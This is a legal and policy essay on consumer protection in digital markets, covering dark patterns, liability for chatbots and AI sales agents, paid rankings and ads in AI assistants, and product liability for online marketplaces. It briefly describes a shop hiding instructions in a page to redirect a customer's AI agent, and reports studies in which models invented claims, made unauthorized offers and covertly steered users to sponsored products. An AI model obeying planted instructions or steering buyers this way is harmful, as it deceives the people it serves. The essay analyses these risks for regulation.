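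The general ban comes with a blacklist of designs that would be unfair in all circumstances. The European Commission put ten designs on the list, including false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) adds fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways of refusing.

Much of this is already illegal. A false stock claim counts as misleading under the current UCPD, and Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, concedes that existing law often bans deceptive design. The argument for the list is that regulators have had to establish unfairness through complex legal assessments, and the designs have spread anyway. The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the proposal as a whole could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost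 time.

Lists go out of date, so the Commission would have the power to add designs without new legislation, whereas under the UCPD only the legislature can change the annex. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over whether the EU treaties allow the Commission to extend outright prohibitions in this way. Sibony and colleagues welcome the power and want it to cover the whole blacklist, since traders also develop new tricks in shops and on doorsteps.

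Other parts of the proposal are milder. Services would have to let users switch off features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay. The Commission considered having these off by default but rejected the idea, partly out of concern for business models. A free trial would become a paid subscription only if the customer expressly agreed at the end of the trial. In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), Busch praises this rule but notes that it covers only free trials, so a seller could avoid it by charging one euro. The proposal would also require clearer pricing for concert or sports tickets whose prices change with demand, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026).

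The proposal has separate rules for AI shopping agents, which Busch describes as keeping consumers in control of automated purchases. Article 10 may also matter for these agents. For example, a shop might hide instructions in its page that lead a customer's agent to buy the more expensive kettle. The general ban arguably covers this because the page has distorted what a consumer bought, even though no person saw anything misleading.

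Parliament and the Council may still change any part of this proposal. The Commission wants the rules to apply 12 months after they enter into force, and *Digitalregeln* cites a timetable under which they would apply in full by 2030 at the latest. For infringements widespread across the EU, the Commission itself could then fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

### Answering for the sales force

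Companies could easily evade rules about what sellers may tell buyers if they could blame their sales staff. In the encyclopedia case of 1937, the salesmen lied at the door, but the FTC's order bound the company. English law had reached a similar position by 1912, when the House of Lords held a firm of solicitors liable for a clerk who cheated a client for his own benefit. A company also can't avoid responsibility by calling its salesmen independent contractors, a defense that a US appeals court rejected in 1957 in a case about a mail-order course in mending cloth. The company picks the sales force, instructs it and keeps the proceeds, so it should be responsible for what its salesmen tell buyers. The DFA would apply the same idea to social-media influencers by requiring the brands that pay them to ensure that they comply.

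A dispute with Air Canada tested whether the idea also covers software. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied in time, but Air Canada refused because it did not give the reduction for trips already taken. The chatbot had linked to another page of the site that gave the correct policy.

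Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal interpreted this as arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and that a customer had no reason to check one page against another. The tribunal awarded damages of about C$650.

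The decision binds no other court, and its legal basis was narrow. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care, so an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have defeated the claim. A regulator's deception claim would have been harder to defend against, because a company can be liable for a message that was likely to mislead even if it took reasonable care.

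The CMA explicitly compared AI agents with staff in its March 2026 guidance, and added that a business is responsible even if another company designed or supplied the agent. It expects businesses to test an agent before using it, have people check its decisions regularly and correct problems quickly. Its guidance on refunds gives the example of an agent that overlooks the shop's own extended returns policy.

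Under the same guidance, a business should tell customers that they are dealing with AI if that might affect their decisions. A 2019 field experiment, cited by Tannenbaum (2026) in *Selling in the Wild*, suggests that it can. Undisclosed chatbots sold loan renewals as well as proficient workers did, but disclosure at the start cut purchases by more than 79.7%. On that evidence, failing to disclose would be a material omission. Customers may care less now. In Tannenbaum's own trial on retail and travel sites, an agent that introduced itself as AI converted 11.26% of the people who chatted with it, compared with 11.20% for human staff.

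On 30 October 2026 the CMA and the UK's regulators for finance, data protection and communications published a joint statement through their Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The statement covers how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents, according to the CMA's announcement, *Agentic AI and consumers*. It thus extends the practice of applying existing law to AI agents from those that businesses use to those that people use for themselves.

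FTC chair Andrew Ferguson took a similar position at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that he said it was not the time for new laws and criticized companies for describing AI agents in human terms to avoid liability. Ferguson argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. The comparison fits an agent that follows instructions better than a chatbot that makes up a refund policy. But the difference hardly matters in a deception case, because the business presented the claim to the customer and the FTC need not prove intent.

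Ferguson has been much more reluctant to pursue the companies that make the tools. In 2024 the FTC imposed an order on Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that the FTC had not shown the substantial, unavoidable injury that unfairness requires, and that Rytr's customers, not Rytr, would do any deceiving. With Ferguson as chair, the FTC withdrew the order at the end of 2025. A shop that rents a chatbot should therefore expect to answer to the FTC for what the chatbot tells customers, and would have to rely on its contract with the supplier to recover the cost.

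Laws that depend on intent are harder to apply to software. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that the main US hacking statute requires a person to gain access intentionally. The mail fraud statute also requires intent. If an AI agent invents a discount that nobody at the company knew about, a prosecutor may find no one with the necessary intent, but the FTC could still bring a deception case.

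### How often a sales agent misinforms buyers

Tannenbaum's trial gives some idea of how many such mistakes businesses will be held responsible for. Between May and September 2026, it randomly divided 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites into groups. Some saw the usual site, some could also chat with Javo, a sales agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, and some could chat with a general-purpose model, GPT-5.2, given the same instructions. On 20 sites, some visitors could chat with the usual human staff. Auditors then read a sample of 5,000 conversations without knowing which system had produced each one.

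Javo made statements that the site's own data did not support in 0.15% of its messages, and the general model did so in 0.56%. An example is a promise to ship a sofa in three days when the real time was four to six weeks. The general model also made three offers that the shops had not authorized, while Javo made none. False urgency and similar pressure tactics appeared in at most 0.05% of the general model's messages.

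These rates are low, but the volumes are large. About 452,000 people chatted with Javo, and a typical conversation had eight messages, perhaps half of them from the agent. That implies roughly 2,700 unsupported claims in five months. The general model had shorter conversations with slightly more people, and the same calculation gives about 7,700 unsupported claims. Many would not have been material, but any that were could have made a shop liable, as Air Canada was.

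Sites with Javo received 0.18 complaints per 1,000 visitors, compared with 0.20 on sites without an agent. This is a weaker test than it looks, because only 8% of visitors used the chat. If they had complained three times as often as everyone else, the overall rate would have risen only to about 0.23. Complaint rates also miss false claims that customers never discover.

Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and many of the sites came from Tannenbaum's network of clients. A filter checked both agents' prices, discounts and policy statements before customers saw them, so a chatbot without such a filter would probably do worse. An agent that repeated a false claim from the catalogue would have passed the audit, because the audit compared messages with the shop's data. Tannenbaum gives no error rate for the human staff, so it is unclear whether software misinforms buyers more often than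 the people it replaces.

At least in simulation, the trial also suggests that a seller can make an agent much more reliable with little or no loss of selling power. Javo's training included 34,000 examples that taught it to stay within a shop's policies and catalogue. A version trained without them scored 7.13 out of 10 on a sales test with simulated customers, against 7.01 for the full version, a difference within the margin of error. On a test of handling retail tasks under a store's rules, the version without them succeeded 58% of the time and the full version 73%.

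## Paid positions in search results and recommendations

A firm can mislead buyers through the order in which it lists what is for sale, even if it says nothing false about any product. Someone who searches for hiking boots and gets a list of ten shops will usually take the first as the best match. If that shop is first because it paid, the buyer has drawn a wrong conclusion.

A paid ranking can mislead people only if they read it as advice. Food manufacturers pay supermarkets for good shelf space, and supermarkets generally don't have to tell customers, presumably because few shoppers think the cereal at eye level is the best. But FTC staff (2002) reasoned in a letter that search engines had historically ranked results by relevance, so consumers could reasonably expect impartial rankings, and an engine that departed from that practice might have to tell them. The staff relied on an older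 principle that advertising must be distinguishable from editorial content. The Commission had already used it against a television advertisement that looked like an independent program and a magazine advertisement that looked like an article.

The law can respond to a biased ranking with a label, a neutral display rule or a ban on selling positions. Suppose an airline owns the system that lists flights from Chicago to Denver and puts its own $240 flight above a rival's $190 flight. Under a labelling rule, the airline could keep that order if it told users about the preference. A neutral display rule would make it rank flights by a criterion such as price or travel time, and the rival might come first. A ban on selling positions would change nothing, because the airline owns the list and pays nobody for its position.

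### Airlines that owned the screen

Around 1980, travel agents in the United States looked up and booked flights on every airline using computer reservations systems that American, United and other airlines had installed in their agencies. In 1983 American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that giving its own flights preferential display was the competitive reason American had built its system. Travelers rarely saw the screen, and even an honest travel agent could pass on the bias without knowing it.

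The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, banned display bias in 1984. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) explains that the market was unlikely to solve the problem because each travel agency relied mainly on one system and airlines had to be on all of them to reach customers. The Board adopted most of its rules to protect competition, but it also based the display rule on its power over deceptive practices. In March 1985 the Transportation Secretary announced that United, American and TWA, which together had over 80% of the market, would voluntarily remove deliberate bias from displays that combined several airlines' flights (Dole (1985), in *Statement by Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Hanford Dole on Computerized Reservation Systems*). The remaining bias suggests that the 1984 rules had left gaps.

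The Department of Transportation, which had taken over the Board's role, let most of the rules expire in January 2004 and the ban on display bias on 31 July. By then the US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems and were selling more tickets through their own websites. The Department conceded that a system with no airline owner might still sell favorable positions. It kept the display rule six months longer because it thought some systems might otherwise start biasing their displays immediately.

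The United States went from a neutrality rule to no specific rule, and then in 2016 to a mixture of neutrality and labelling that also covers the flight search sites consumers use. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016), a site must give the most prominent places to the flights that best meet the criteria the user selected. It may favor an airline because of its identity only if it states in a notice at the top of each results page that the order is not neutral.

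The EU has had a code of conduct for reservation systems since 1989 and may soon go further. The European Commission's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on multimodal booking* (2026), a proposal of 13 May that is not yet law, would cover services that compare or sell tickets from several plane, train, bus or ferry operators. Small and medium-sized firms would be exempt, and a general search engine would not be covered merely because its results include tickets. By default, services would have to rank offers on criteria such as final price, travel time or emissions. An operator could still pay a consumer service for prominence, but the service could use the paid ranking only if the traveler asked for it, and would have to label the paid offers. Few travelers seem likely to ask for paid offers first, so in practice the rule would come close to a ban on paid ranking.

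A neutrality rule suits flights because most travelers care about a few things that a computer can measure. Nobody can write a similar list of criteria for every web search, and regulators relied on labels for search engines.

### Sponsored links

In 1998 a search engine called GoTo.com began auctioning places in its results. Shops bid for each click, and the highest bidder appeared first. Other search sites soon carried paid listings. In July 2001 Commercial Alert, a campaign group, complained to the FTC that seven companies, including Microsoft and AOL Time Warner, were inserting advertisements into search results without clearly telling users.

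The staff replied to this complaint in a letter of June 2002, which distinguished paid placement, where a site pays to rank higher, from paid inclusion, where a site pays to be in the pool that the engine searches. Paid placement needed a clear label. Paid inclusion was less troubling if it did not affect the ranking, and could help consumers by adding sites, but engines still had to explain it. Of the seven companies' 12 search sites, 11 already kept paid results apart from the rest. Some used fairly clear labels such as "Sponsored Links", but others used "Spotlight" or "Products and Services", or no label at all. The staff did not recommend formal action but sent search companies letters asking them to improve their labels.

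A survey that the FTC staff cited shows the obstacles to making labels effective. About 60% of US internet users had not heard that search engines accepted payment to display some results more prominently. Once told, 80% said it was important for search engines to disclose this, but 56% said a clear disclosure would make no difference to them.

In 2013 the FTC's staff wrote again, to seven general search engines and 17 specialized ones for shopping, travel and local businesses. The staff said that search engines had at first followed its 2002 letter but that compliance had since declined. It was concerned that the colored shading behind advertisements had become so faint that consumers might not detect it, and cited a survey in which people failed to recognize that a page contained advertisements about half the time. It asked for stronger shading, a border or both, with a consistent label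 above the advertisements or at their upper left. An engine that read results aloud would have to say which were advertisements. Search Engine Land's *FTC Updates Search Engine Ad Disclosure Guidelines After “Decline In Compliance”* quotes much of the letter.

Half of users would count as the "significant minority" that the FTC's deception test requires, provided their reading was reasonable. Yet both times the agency only sent letters. Mary Engle, the official who signed the 2013 covering letter, told Search Engine Land that in any enforcement action the FTC would have to prove that a display was deceptive. That is difficult when the display changes one shade at a time and no single change makes much difference. The year before, the site's founder had complained in *A Letter To The FTC Regarding Search Engine Disclosure Compliance* that the agency seemed to be failing to enforce its guidelines.

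The FTC did act when a site lied outright about its rankings. LendEDU, which compared student loans and other financial products, told visitors that its ratings were objective, but the FTC said the company sold the positions. LendEDU agreed in 2020 to pay $350,000.

### Whether people notice the label

In 2014 and 2015 the FTC tested whether its advice would help, and in December 2017 it published the results in a staff report, *Blurred Lines*. The researchers captured four Google and Bing results pages and four media pages with "native" advertisements, which look like the articles around them. They made a second version of each page with clearer labels. One change, described in MediaPost's *FTC: 'Common Sense' Techniques Improve Ad Disclosures*, replaced the word "sponsored" above Google's shopping results with a yellow icon reading "Ads". The researchers showed the original advertisements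 to 24 people and the modified ones to another 24, tracked their eye movements and interviewed them.

The clearer labels raised the share of people who recognized an advertisement by 21 percentage points overall, according to DWT's *FTC Issues Staff Report on Consumer Recognition of Paid Advertising* (2018). Manatt's *FTC Tests How Blurred the Ad Lines Are* reports gains of 10 to 45 points in 13 of the 17 conditions tested. This is good evidence that design affects whether people recognize ads, since the changes were modest and the products were the same.

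The study was small, though. With 24 people in a group, a gain of 10 percentage points means that two or three more people spotted the advertisement. Covington & Burling's *FTC Studies Effectiveness of Disclosures in Contexts of Search Engines* (2018) notes that the researchers judged for themselves whether a participant had recognized an advertisement, and that they did not test the changes one at a time. The combined effect was statistically significant, but the study does not show whether the icon, the border or the wording produced it.

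Even with the better labels, a significant share of people missed some advertisements. DWT reports that other participants thought any result promoting a business was an advertisement. A label gave these people no information, because they already distrusted the unpaid results.

Labels therefore seem to have worked when they were conspicuous, but often they were not. A search engine earns money when people click on advertisements, so it has a reason to make the labels as inconspicuous as the regulator will allow. The FTC showed in a laboratory how to make them more noticeable, but its guidance was voluntary, so the search engines still designed the labels.

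*Blurred Lines* also measured whether people recognized advertisements, not what they bought. A person who recognizes an advertisement may still click on it, and may be right to, since the advertiser might sell the boots they want.

### Who is responsible for a paid result

Two Australian cases distinguish what an advertiser claims from what a ranking implies. In the earlier case, as Mulcahy and Paterson explain, some businesses had bought their competitors' names as keywords, so people who searched for one firm saw an advertisement for another. Australia's consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), sued Google for displaying several of these advertisements between 2005 and 2008.

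In *Google Inc v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2013), the High Court of Australia unanimously ruled that Google had not made the misleading claims in advertisements shown in its search results. The trial judge had found that the advertisements were misleading but that Google had not made the claims, and an appeal court had then held that it had. The High Court reasoned that advertisers had created the links, and that ordinary and reasonable users would have understood that the claims came from the advertisers and that Google did not endorse them.

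The reasoning depends on users knowing that a sponsored link is an advertisement. The label that protects buyers from a mistaken belief also protected Google from liability for what the advertisers wrote. A few months later, FTC staff cited a survey in which people missed the advertisements about half the time. The survey doesn't contradict the ruling, because the court asked what a reasonable user would understand, not what most users noticed. Still, it is uncomfortable that an intermediary gets the legal benefit of a label even if many people overlook it.

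Trivago, a hotel comparison site, could not blame its advertisers for its ranking, because it produced the ranking itself. For each hotel, it collected offers from booking sites such as Expedia and displayed one in green in a separate column. Each booking site bid the fee it would pay Trivago whenever someone clicked on its offer. Trivago told the booking sites that a higher bid made a prominent position more likely, but the ACCC argued that it did not adequately tell consumers. Its television advertisements promised "your ideal hotel for the best price".

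According to the Federal Court of Australia's decision in *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020), Trivago's highlighted offer was the cheapest in only 33.2% of listings. In 95.9% of the remaining listings, the booking site behind the highlighted offer had bid a higher fee than the site with the cheapest offer. The price differences were mostly small, and exceeded 10% in only about 12% of listings. Over about 13 months, visitors clicked on highlighted offers in over 20 million visits but opened the list of further deals in only 4.73 million.

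The ACCC's expert trained a model to predict which offer would win the top position, and found that the fee contributed 53% to 59% of the prediction and the price about 1%. Trivago's expert varied the inputs to the company's actual algorithm and concluded that price mattered most, with the fee contributing 34% to 45%. The trial judge did not have to choose between the methods, because the fee was very significant under both.

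Trivago's expert also made the best argument for paid ranking, which is that a booking site can afford to bid more if people who click on its offer tend to book, perhaps because it includes breakfast or free cancellation. The bid may therefore carry information about quality that Trivago did not otherwise use. The judge rejected this inference because neither expert could see how the booking sites decided their bids. A site could also bid more just because it charged more.

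Trivago lost at trial and on appeal, although it had partly explained its ranking in linked pages and hover text. The court later ordered it to pay A$44.7 million. According to the ACCC, Trivago admitted that it had earned about A$58 million in fees from clicks on offers that were not the cheapest, and that consumers had overpaid booking sites by about A$38 million. The penalty was smaller than the fees, although Trivago would have earned some fees from honest rankings too. The ACCC had started the case in August 2018, and proving that the site had misrepresented its ranking took years and two experts on the source code.

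### The European rule of 2019

The EU tried to shorten such disputes by adding an entry to the UCPD's blacklist. A 2019 directive, which member states have had to apply since May 2022, makes it unfair in all circumstances to answer a consumer's online search without clearly disclosing any paid advertisement, or any payment made specifically to rank higher. The entry bans only paid ranking that the trader does not disclose.

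A specific ban on undisclosed paid positions requires an authority to prove less than a general rule on misleading practices does. If a site like Trivago sold positions without telling users clearly, the authority would have to prove the payment, its effect on the ranking and the lack of clear disclosure, but not that the average consumer had been misled into a decision.

According to its preamble, the directive also covers indirect payment, such as a seller accepting a higher commission on each sale in return for a better position. Ordinary listing fees do not count unless they are meant to buy a higher rank. A related provision requires marketplaces and comparison sites to tell users the main factors that determine their rankings. That disclosure would have come closer than a "sponsored" label to giving Trivago's users the information they lacked.

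The directive requires disclosure to be clear, but that does not ensure that labels are noticeable, and national authorities have to decide whether a grey word beside a product is clear enough. The FTC's staff faced much the same question in 2013, though the consequences of getting it wrong are greater for a trader in Europe.

### Advertisements in AI assistants

OpenAI launched advertisements in ChatGPT, the largest AI assistant, in the United States in February 2026 and announced in August that it would extend them to 31 European countries (Kitson 2026, *ChatGPT ads are being rolled out to 31 European countries*). That month the advertising business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year (The News International 2026, *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to more countries*). By 21 October the ads were available in 89 countries (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*), and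 the number of advertisers had risen from 20,000 in late August to over 100,000 (The Information, *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*).

Microsoft began showing advertisements in its Bing chatbot in 2023. Since May 2025, Google has placed advertisements on desktop computers in its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. It added eleven more countries by that December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026).

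OpenAI's ad format resembles a search page that separates paid results from the rest. An image in GadgetBond's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Ads in 31 European markets* (2026) shows ChatGPT's advice on choosing a coffee machine, followed by a separate advertisement for an espresso machine with a sponsored label. A person who sees the label can attribute the advice to ChatGPT and the advertisement to the advertiser, which is the distinction the High Court of Australia relied on.

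Sales commissions are harder to see, because they attach to the recommendation itself. Meta hopes to fund Muse from transaction fees on the purchases Muse makes. When OpenAI introduced buying inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that merchants would pay a small fee on each completed purchase and that the fee would not influence product results. It also said that one factor in ChatGPT's choice among merchants selling the same product would be whether they had enabled this checkout.

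Suppose two shops sell the same headphones for €300. One pays an assistant's operator a 2% commission and the other pays 6%, so the operator earns €6 or €18 depending on which shop the assistant recommends. If the 6% shop comes first because of its commission, the 2019 directive's preamble suggests that the operator has taken an indirect payment for ranking and must disclose it. If every paying shop pays 3%, the fee gives the operator no reason to prefer one of them to another, but it does give a reason to leave out shops that pay nothing. Trivago did something similar by hiding offers whose bids fell below a minimum. Under its 2002 letter, the FTC would have called the uniform fee paid inclusion and asked the operator to explain it.

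Much of this law already seems to reach AI assistants. In its 2013 update, the FTC advised that paid results should be clearly distinguishable whatever form search takes "now or in the future", and mentioned voice assistants. FTC staff applied the idea to generative AI in a May 2023 blog post, writing that people should know if an answer steers them to a product because of a commercial relationship. The EU's 2019 directive defines ranking as the relative prominence given to products, whatever technology the trader uses, so a chatbot that names one coffee machine first has arguably ranked it. However, the blacklist applies to answers to an online search query, and it is less clear that someone discussing a new kitchen has made a query if the assistant brings up coffee machines. Even then, an authority could use the general rules on misleading omissions.

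British law has no special provision for AI assistants, but CMS thinks a provider could commit a misleading practice if a consumer authorizes a purchase without learning that the seller paid for the assistant to promote the product.

### Sponsorship inside the answer

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people, in which 64.6% called paid content in AI answers unacceptable and 4.2% called it acceptable. Many worried that they would miss hidden advertisements because they trusted the AI. The survey is very small, and the 2002 survey about search engines showed that people can object to a practice and keep using the service. But a much larger experiment supports their worry about missing advertisements.

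In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive, using either an ordinary search engine or a conversation with one of five leading AI models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The search engine gave those books better positions, and the models promoted them. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with the search engine and 61.2% of the time with the AI.

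A fifth of the catalogue was sponsored, so people choosing without any influence would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Placement in search results therefore seems to have had little effect, while the conversation roughly tripled the rate. Most participants did not notice the steering, and when the researchers told the models to hide their intent, fewer than 10% did.

Adding a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the models' influence. This is worse news for labelling than the findings of *Blurred Lines*, where the problem was that people overlooked the label. The difference is probably that a label beside a search result warns people before they have formed a view and leaves them nine other results to consider. In a conversation, the model has already explained why the book suits the reader, and the label does not undo the effect of that explanation. Choosing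 an e-book carries little risk, so people spending €900 on a laptop may be harder to persuade. Salvi and colleagues also tested models instructed to promote products within the conversation, whereas the published image of ChatGPT's format shows the advertisement after the answer. Their result is a reason for regulators to require that separation.

Models readily favor sponsored options when an operator asks them to. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that when Wu and colleagues gently nudged 23 models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, most of them recommended it. The old airline systems had the same bias, produced here by an instruction that the traveler doesn't see. The experiment is not evidence that any company gives models such instructions.

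The paper then tested four replies a user could type, on ten open-source models and two from OpenAI. The most effective, a request of roughly twenty words for a comparison table, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in the open-source models and to zero in OpenAI's. The user in effect imposes a neutral display rule on the conversation, which probably works because a table puts the prices side by side and leaves less room for persuasion.

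Few shoppers will think to do this, but a regulator could require assistants to show such a comparison whenever someone asks for a flight, a hotel room or a particular model of headphones. These products differ in a few measurable ways, so it would be fairly easy to check whether the display was neutral. It would be much harder for a request like "a nice present for my aunt", which has no correct ranking to compare against, so an operator could defend almost any recommendation. For such requests, a ban on letting payment influence the answer would be easier to state than a neutrality rule, but enforcers would need the system's instructions and payment records to detect a breach.

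When an agent buys on its own within a preset budget, the user may not see a "sponsored" label before the money is spent. The agent may react to the label, sometimes oddly, but the user learns of the sponsorship from a receipt, if at all. Disclosure would then have to come when the user chooses the agent, and it would have to cover all future purchases in general terms, such as "we earn more from some shops than from others". That would not tell the user whether the commission affected the choice of a particular kettle, so protecting the user would require a duty on the provider beyond disclosure.

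## Who counts as the seller of a defective product

A defective product can burn down a house, a much larger loss than a buyer usually suffers from a biased ranking. The owner then has to find a firm that is legally responsible and able to pay. For most of the nineteenth century, English and American law made this difficult through privity, the rule that only a party to a contract could sue over it. A buyer could sue the shop, and the shop could sue the wholesaler, but the buyer normally could not sue the manufacturer. A guest hurt by the same product often could not sue anyone.

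### The slow end of privity

In *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842), Wright had a contract with the Postmaster General to keep mail coaches in repair. One broke down because of a hidden defect and left its driver, Winterbottom, lame. Winterbottom worked for a different contractor, and the English court rejected his claim because he had no contract with Wright. Lord Abinger feared that otherwise every passenger, and even a passer-by, could sue when a coach overturned. Wright had agreed a price with one customer and could not have estimated what he might owe to strangers.

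Courts applied the rule to manufacturers too, with exceptions for especially dangerous goods such as mislabelled poison. As more goods reached buyers through dealers, the rule increasingly protected the firm most likely to have caused the defect. In *MacPherson v Buick* (1916), Donald MacPherson had bought a car from a dealer, and one of its wooden wheels collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another firm and had not inspected it properly. Benjamin Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, held that a manufacturer must take care if its product would be dangerous when badly made and the manufacturer knows that people other than the first purchaser will use it. He pointed out that the dealer, who had bought the car from Buick, was the one person almost certain not to use it.

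MacPherson still had to prove carelessness, which is hard for someone outside the factory. A warranty claim did not require that proof, but it required a contract. New Jersey's highest court removed that requirement in *Henningsen v Bloomfield Motors* (1960). Claus Henningsen had bought a Plymouth as a gift for his wife, Helen, and the steering failed while she was driving. The printed contract promised little more than replacement parts. The court refused to enforce that limit, partly because the main American carmakers all used the same form and buyers could not bargain over it. It also let Helen rely on an implied warranty from the manufacturer, Chrysler, although she had signed nothing and Chrysler had sold the car only to a dealer.

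A warranty that the maker never gave the injured person and could not refuse to give was hardly a contract. In 1963, about 120 years after the mail coach case, California's Supreme Court stopped using the language of contract and held the manufacturer of a power tool strictly liable, meaning liable for injuries from a defect without proof of carelessness. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and practising lawyers, put a similar rule into its 1965 summary of tort law as Section 402A, and most states adopted it. Under Section 402A, a professional seller is liable even if it took all possible care and the injured person bought nothing from it.

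### Why the shop pays too

Chester Vandermark's new Ford swerved off a California freeway and hit a light post, apparently because of a brake fault. He sued both Ford and the dealer, and in *Vandermark v Ford* (1964) the California Supreme Court extended strict liability to retailers. The California Court of Appeal's *Bolger v. Amazon.com, LLC* (2020) quotes the *Vandermark* court's reasons. Retailers are part of the business of getting goods to the public and should bear some of the cost of injuries. Sometimes the retailer is the only firm an injured person can reach. Retailers may also be able to press manufacturers to make safer goods. And because retailers and manufacturers deal with each other regularly, they can settle between themselves who finally pays.

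The opposing argument is known as the sealed-container defence. A grocer cannot check a tin of salmon without opening and spoiling it, so making the grocer pay for a defect prevents no accidents. It adds legal costs when the grocer recovers the money from the cannery, and it may ruin a small shop if the cannery has gone bankrupt. Supporters of retailer liability reply that grocers choose their suppliers and can drop a bad one, which is more convincing for a supermarket chain than for a village shop.

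Many states now give retailers some protection, though Law360's *Retailers Must Navigate State Innocent-Seller Law Patchwork* notes that the degree varies. Maryland's sealed-container statute withdraws the retailer's defense if the injured person cannot identify the manufacturer, serve it with a lawsuit or collect a judgment from it. So even a state that protects retailers may make them pay when the manufacturer is out of reach. Supporters and opponents of retailer liability mostly disagree about cases where a known and solvent manufacturer could pay. A vendor on an online marketplace is often neither known nor solvent, so both views would seem to favor the injured buyer, but only if the marketplace counts as a seller.

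### The dog collar

Amazon sells its own goods and also lets more than a million outside vendors sell through its website. Some ship their goods themselves. Others pay for a service called Fulfilled by Amazon, in which Amazon stores, packs and ships the goods.

In January 2015 Heather Oberdorf of Pennsylvania was walking her dog when a ring on its collar broke. The leash sprang back and permanently blinded her in one eye. She had bought the collar on Amazon from a vendor called The Furry Gang, which shipped it from Nevada. Afterwards nobody, including a private investigator Amazon hired, could find The Furry Gang or the manufacturer.

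In the 1970s, in deciding whether a company that leased trucks was strictly liable, Pennsylvania courts developed a four-factor test for firms that were not clearly sellers. In 1989 the state's Supreme Court used the test to decide that an auctioneer was not the seller of a defective tractor. Amazon compared itself to the auctioneer. In *Heather Oberdorf v. Amazon.com Inc*, Roth (2019), writing for two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel, applied the same factors and concluded that Amazon was a seller.

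| Factor | Auctioneer, 1989 | Amazon, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the only firm the injured person can sue? | No, the owner of the tractor was there to sue | Yes, nobody could find The Furry Gang |
| Would liability encourage safety? | No, it had no part in design or manufacture | Yes, it can remove any product or vendor |
| Is it better placed than the buyer to stop defective goods? | No, it had no continuing relationship with manufacturers | Yes, it deals with vendors repeatedly and collects complaints |
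| Can it spread the cost? | Yes, but with little benefit | Yes, through its fees and the vendors' promise to reimburse it |

The first factor looks unfair to Amazon, because its liability seems to depend on whether a vendor happens to disappear. Roth answered that Amazon had made it easy for vendors to disappear by letting them communicate with customers only through its site and not checking whether an injured customer could bring the vendors to court.

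Judge Anthony Scirica dissented. He argued that a court should consider the four factors only after finding that the defendant is a seller, which nearly always means someone who transfers ownership or possession to the customer. Amazon had never owned or touched the collar. It had provided a market, like the auctioneer, and Scirica said the law does not treat shopping malls, credit card companies or newspapers with classified advertisements as sellers either. He added that strict liability would force Amazon to change its business model, since it did not select the vendors' products or generally check them for danger. Roth replied that a company should not escape liability by adopting a business model that neglects safety.

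In August 2019, the full court agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's decision. In June 2020, the judges could not predict what Pennsylvania's highest court would decide, so they asked it directly (Smith, 2020, *Oberdorf v. Amazon.com Inc*). It agreed to answer, but Oberdorf reached a deal with Amazon that September (Clough, 2020, *Amazon Bypasses Pa. High Court Liability Ruling With Deal*), and the question remained open.

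### The headlamp

In May 2019, six weeks before the Oberdorf ruling, another federal appeals court ruled for Amazon in a case where the company had done more than it had in Oberdorf. Trung Cao of Maryland bought friends an LED headlamp from a vendor called Dream Light. Its batteries apparently malfunctioned and set fire to the friends' house, causing $313,166.57 in damage. Their insurer, Erie, paid and then sued Amazon.

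Dream Light had used Fulfilled by Amazon. Erie argued that Amazon controlled the transaction so completely that it was no different from a hardware store, since the customer ordered from Amazon, paid Amazon and received a parcel Amazon packed. Amazon argued that it was not the seller because it had never owned the headlamp.

*Erie Insurance Company v. Amazon.com, Inc* (Niemeyer, 2019) held that Amazon was not the seller of a headlamp supplied by Dream Light, because Maryland law defines a seller as someone who transfers title (legal ownership) for a price. Dream Light kept title while the headlamp was in Amazon's warehouse, set the price and wrote the description. The court thought Amazon's services did not make it a seller, just as delivering the parcel did not make UPS one. It rejected Amazon's other defence, federal immunity for third-party content, because Erie's claim concerned a sale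 rather than something Amazon had published.

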